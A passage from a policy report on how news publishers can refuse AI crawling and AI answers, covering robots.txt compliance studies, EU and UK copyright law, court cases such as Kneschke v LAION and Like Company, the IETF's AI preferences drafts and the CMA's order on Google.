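Bots complied less with stricter robots.txt rules, which is a problem for a newspaper that refuses all crawling. Crawlers that gather data for search marketing complied most. AI search crawlers and AI assistants, which fetch pages for users, came close behind, which surprised the researchers because the press had reported that AI bots ignored robots.txt. But the researchers also found that AI search crawlers rarely checked the file, which is hard to reconcile with their high compliance, so the ranking deserves little weight.

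Companies' statements were a poor guide to what their bots did. BrightEdge, a marketing company, said its bot respected the file, but the bot scored badly on compliance. Several bots whose operators had said they would ignore the file complied fairly well. These results come from one institution's sites, and AI companies may well be more eager to copy news than that institution's pages.

TollBit, which charges AI companies for access to publishers' sites, reported from publishers' data that 3.3 per cent of AI bots' requests went against robots.txt in the last quarter of 2024, and about 13 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. The rise does not show that any company changed its behaviour, because a bot that never reads the file would break more rules if more publishers told bots to stay out.

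In August 2025 Cloudflare reported a test like the one with the caraway-seed recipe. It said it had set up new websites that no search engine had listed, told all bots to keep out in the sites' robots.txt files, and then asked Perplexity about the sites. Perplexity gave detailed answers. According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bots, Perplexity sent others disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. In the same test, ChatGPT read the file and stopped. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's, and that fetching a page because a user asked for it isn't crawling.

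The evidence suggests that robots.txt works tolerably well for training crawlers that big companies declare, and less reliably for user-triggered fetches. News publishers need the opposite, because a newspaper loses readers when a chatbot fetches and summarises that morning's report. Several companies claim an exemption for such fetches. OpenAI added its caveat in December 2025, after the university's test, so the good score for AI assistants may be out of date.

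### The European reservation of rights

In the EU, a publisher's opt-out can have legal force against any company. The European Copyright Society (2025), a group of academics, describes two exceptions for text and data mining in the 2019 copyright directive. The directive defines mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form". One exception covers scientific research, and rightsholders cannot opt out of it.

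The other, in Article 4, covers mining for any purpose, including commercial training, if the miner has lawful access to the work and the rightsholder has not expressly reserved the right to mine. Mining is therefore allowed if the rightsholder does nothing, just as AI answers are allowed if a publisher leaves the Search Console setting unchanged. For content on the open web, the reservation should be machine-readable.

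A company that copies pages for training despite a valid reservation needs another legal basis, usually a licence. Without one it infringes copyright, but the publisher has to sue in a national court and show that the company made the copies. That is hard to show because the tests for detecting whether a work was used in training are weak.

The EU's AI Act adds a duty that a regulator can enforce. Since 2 August 2025, companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the EU have had to maintain a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect reservations of rights. They must also publish a summary of their training content. For scraped text, the Commission's template asks large companies to list the top 10 per cent of domains by volume, which may include a national newspaper's site but probably not a local one's.

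The Act does not settle which signals a company has to recognise. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *European Copyright Society Opinion on Copyright and Generative AI* (2025) lists this among the questions that need an answer. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act that the Commission published in July 2025, supplies part of one. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to:

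- use crawlers that follow robots.txt, and respect other widely adopted machine-readable signals
- leave paywalls and similar barriers intact, and avoid known piracy sites
- reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works
- give rightsholders a contact point for complaints.

The chapter also encourages signatories that run search engines to ensure that opting out of training does not harm a site's indexing. This is much weaker than the UK order, which forbids Google to penalise sites for opting out. The code's crawling commitments cover the collection of training data, but not pages that a chatbot fetches to answer a question.

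Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta funded, Biga (2026) argues that the EU's opt-out can work only with clear criteria for a valid reservation and standardised machine-readable signals. Meta has an interest in a narrow definition of a valid reservation, but the point is sound, because a company cannot obey an opt-out it cannot reliably find.

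The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION* notes that the Commission can also have a model withdrawn from the European market. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Publishers cannot bring a case under these provisions themselves.

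### What counts as a valid reservation

Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, sued LAION, a non-profit that had downloaded one of his pictures while compiling a dataset for AI training. The website that offered the picture had terms of use, written in ordinary English, that banned automated copying. In September 2024 a Hamburg court ruled for LAION under the research exception. Morrison Foerster's *To Scrape or Not to Scrape?* explains that the court also commented on the commercial exception, though it did not have to decide on it. The court was inclined to treat the written terms as machine-readable, depending on the technology available when the picture was copied.

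Most lawyers had taken the opposite view and favoured signals such as robots.txt, according to Wolters Kluwer. In December 2025 the Hamburg appeal court also ruled for LAION, but it did not accept that the terms had been machine-readable in 2021, when LAION made its copy. Because the test depends on the technology of the day, the result could be different now that language models can read legal terms. Until a higher court settles this, a publisher that relies only on its terms is taking a risk.

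Signals in robots.txt can fail too. In October 2024 an Amsterdam court rejected the Dutch publisher DPG Media's argument that it had validly reserved its rights against HowardsHome, a news-monitoring company. DPG's robots.txt file named several AI crawlers, such as GPTBot, but not the one HowardsHome used.

A reservation can also be too broad. According to the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs, the Budapest Court of Appeal has treated large-scale scraping and indexing as text and data mining. If the EU's highest court agrees, Article 4 would govern nearly all automated reading of the open web. A publisher that reserved "text and data mining" without qualification might then be refusing search engines as well as AI developers.

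### The Like Company case

That Hungarian litigation led to the first case about generative AI at the EU's Court of Justice. Like Company, which runs news websites in Hungary, says that Google's Gemini chatbot infringed its rights as a press publisher between June 2023 and May 2024. The court has not ruled, but on 3 November 2026 one of its advocates general, whose advice does not bind the judges, set out his view in the court's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

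Advocate General Maciej Szpunar discusses training at length in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), although he thinks the judges should not decide on it. Nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and in his view training is not an "online use" that the press publishers' right covers. He adds, for completeness, that the mining exception generally permits training, which he accepts involves acts of reproduction. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio and Guadamuz, 2026), a study that Google funded, argues that training as such does not involve reproduction. A publisher that reserves its rights can withdraw permission to train if training needs the exception, but can restrict only the copying that comes before training if training itself involves no reproduction.

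Szpunar would find that an AI answer may infringe a publisher's right if the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall, or if the answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts. The company that runs the chatbot is responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them.

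Like Company's own example probably fails this test, because an answer that invents its details can hardly be copying the article's expression. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), one of the company's sites reported that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When asked to summarise the article, Gemini described a pool 25 metres long and public criticism of the plan, neither of which was in the article.

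Two parts of Szpunar's opinion would help publishers that want to refuse. He rejects Google's argument that a publisher who leaves its pages open has implicitly agreed to chatbots using them. He also gives technical barriers legal weight, though it is not clear that robots.txt would qualify. According to the press release, the barriers must be "effective", for example a paywall, whereas any crawler can ignore robots.txt. A publisher that wants to rely on this part of the opinion should also block AI crawlers at the server.

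Szpunar believes that his reading leaves publishers in "a strong bargaining position vis-à-vis chatbot providers", because chatbots need news articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counted 34 points in the opinion that make claims about the market, of which 18 cite no source and none cites a competition authority. He notes that Szpunar says blocking Google's bots may harm how a site appears in search, and that a chatbot refused by one publisher can turn to the next.

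The Search Console setting already removes much of the risk to how a site appears in search. But any chatbot can replace one publisher with another, as Google could with the five newspapers whose stories were interchangeable.

Szpunar gave a second opinion on 19 November, about a Belgian law on payments to publishers. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), he thinks a country may make online services negotiate under a regulator's supervision and hand over the information needed to work out a price, as long as the publisher can still refuse and both sides are free not to sign. If the judges agree, EU countries could help publishers bargain but could not force a deal on either side.

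Slides titled *Copyright and wrong* summarise the European Parliament's Voss report, which goes further. The report recommends requiring press publishers' express consent before AI systems retrieve their articles. It also recommends presuming that a developer trained on protected works if the developer failed its transparency duties. These recommendations do not change the law.

### The UK's unfinished policy

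UK copyright law's exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research, so a company that copies British publishers' articles in the UK to train a commercial model needs a licence whether or not they have opted out. On paper, this gives them a stronger position than European publishers, but developers can train elsewhere. During its High Court trial against Stability AI in 2025, Getty Images dropped its claim about the training of Stability's image generator because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. It then lost its argument that the finished model was itself an infringing copy. Getty's appeal, described in Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026. The appeal concerns the argument about the finished model, so it will not settle whether training in the UK would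 infringe.

In December 2024 the government proposed, as its preferred option, an exception like the EU's with an opt-out. Musicians, writers and publishers objected that this would put the burden on them. On 18 March 2026 the government said it no longer preferred that option, but it did not choose another.

Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons committee on culture and media, wrote in a letter of 13 October that the government had not yet said what regulatory action it intended to take, and that it was unclear which minister was in charge after departments were reorganised (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She also asked when the government would publish its promised review of how creators can control their work online. Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, had asked for a legal duty to disclose training data, but the government told its signatories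 in August that the review would look at best practice in disclosure.

The CMA's order is separate from copyright policy, so a newspaper that leaves its news pages on "include" has declined one way of opting out, but it has not necessarily given Google a copyright licence to use those pages.

### A common vocabulary for refusals

The IETF's working group on AI preferences is working on a way for sites to refuse a particular use of their pages, such as AI answers, without blocking a whole crawler. One of its drafts defines the uses that a publisher can allow or refuse. The other specifies how to attach those choices to content, through robots.txt or the headers that a server sends with each page.

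A company could then run a single crawler, read the preference and apply it to each use. Open Future, the organisation of one of the vocabulary's editors, reported in *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) that participants at a two-day meeting in July 2025 largely supported the approach but left two issues open. The working group made a final call for objections to the vocabulary that September but could not reach consensus.

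According to the IETF group's minutes from spring 2026 (IETF, 2026), its chairs cut back the contentious terms to get a minimal version finished, and members made progress at meetings but very little between them. The hardest part is separating the use of a page to produce a link from its use to produce an answer, and the companies taking part have a commercial interest in where that line is drawn.

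The group's page, IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, gave August 2026 as the target for both documents. That month Keller and Thomson (2026) published a new version of *AI Preference Vocabulary* with a warning that its contents did not reflect consensus. The draft on attaching preferences had expired. In October, Google and three other companies backed a label against training that avoids the argument about AI answers.

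Even a finished standard would not by itself bind AI companies. The IETF working group is not designing any means of enforcement, and its chairs compare the work to robots.txt. The standard's value would come from the laws that refer to it. If the IETF had standardised a signal, a court or the Commission would find it hard to deny that the signal was machine-readable. The Code of Practice already commits its signatories to follow robots.txt as the IETF defines it, including later versions.

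### Two tiers of obligation

Google's complaint about unequal treatment, which the International Center for Law and Economics shared, was that parts of the order could put it under "heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals". For a British publisher, the difference looks like this:

| | Google | AI company with named crawlers | Scraper in disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to refuse | Search Console and Google-Extended | robots.txt or a block | A block, if the site recognises the visitor |
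| Who can act if the company ignores the refusal | The CMA, or the publisher in court | The publisher, under copyright law | The publisher, if it can find out who the operator is |
| Click figures for AI answers | Required | Up to the company | None |
| Clear links to sources | Required | Up to the company | None |

Google is right that the tiers exist, but the order offsets an advantage that Google gets from search and its rivals never had. Google also doesn't seem short of material compared with those rivals, since more publishers in the IPTC's count blocked OpenAI's training crawler than blocked Google-Extended.

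The objection is stronger against the duties on click figures and attribution. Readers need a clear link to the source in ChatGPT as much as in AI Overviews, and publishers deciding whether to admit OpenAI's search crawler would like to know how many visits it brings. The CMA doesn't have the power to impose these duties on other companies, but that isn't an argument against someone else imposing them.

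The order could also distort competition. If major newsrooms withdrew from Google's answers while a rival kept fetching their pages despite robots.txt, the rival would gain better sources by ignoring their opt-outs. User-triggered fetches make this possible, but the effect must be tiny so far because so few publishers have left Google's answers.

Weakening the order would not help with any of this, because publishers would lose some protection against Google without gaining any against other companies. The EU avoids the problem, at least for training, by setting minimum requirements for every supplier of general-purpose models and adding duties for dominant firms through competition law. The UK has imposed the extra duties on Google but has no workable minimum for other companies, and only Parliament can create one.

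The CMA has promised to keep the order under review so that its effects do not conflict with the government's copyright policy. The review could hurt publishers as well as help them. If Parliament adopted a weak opt-out for all AI companies, Google would have a good argument for reducing its own obligations to match.
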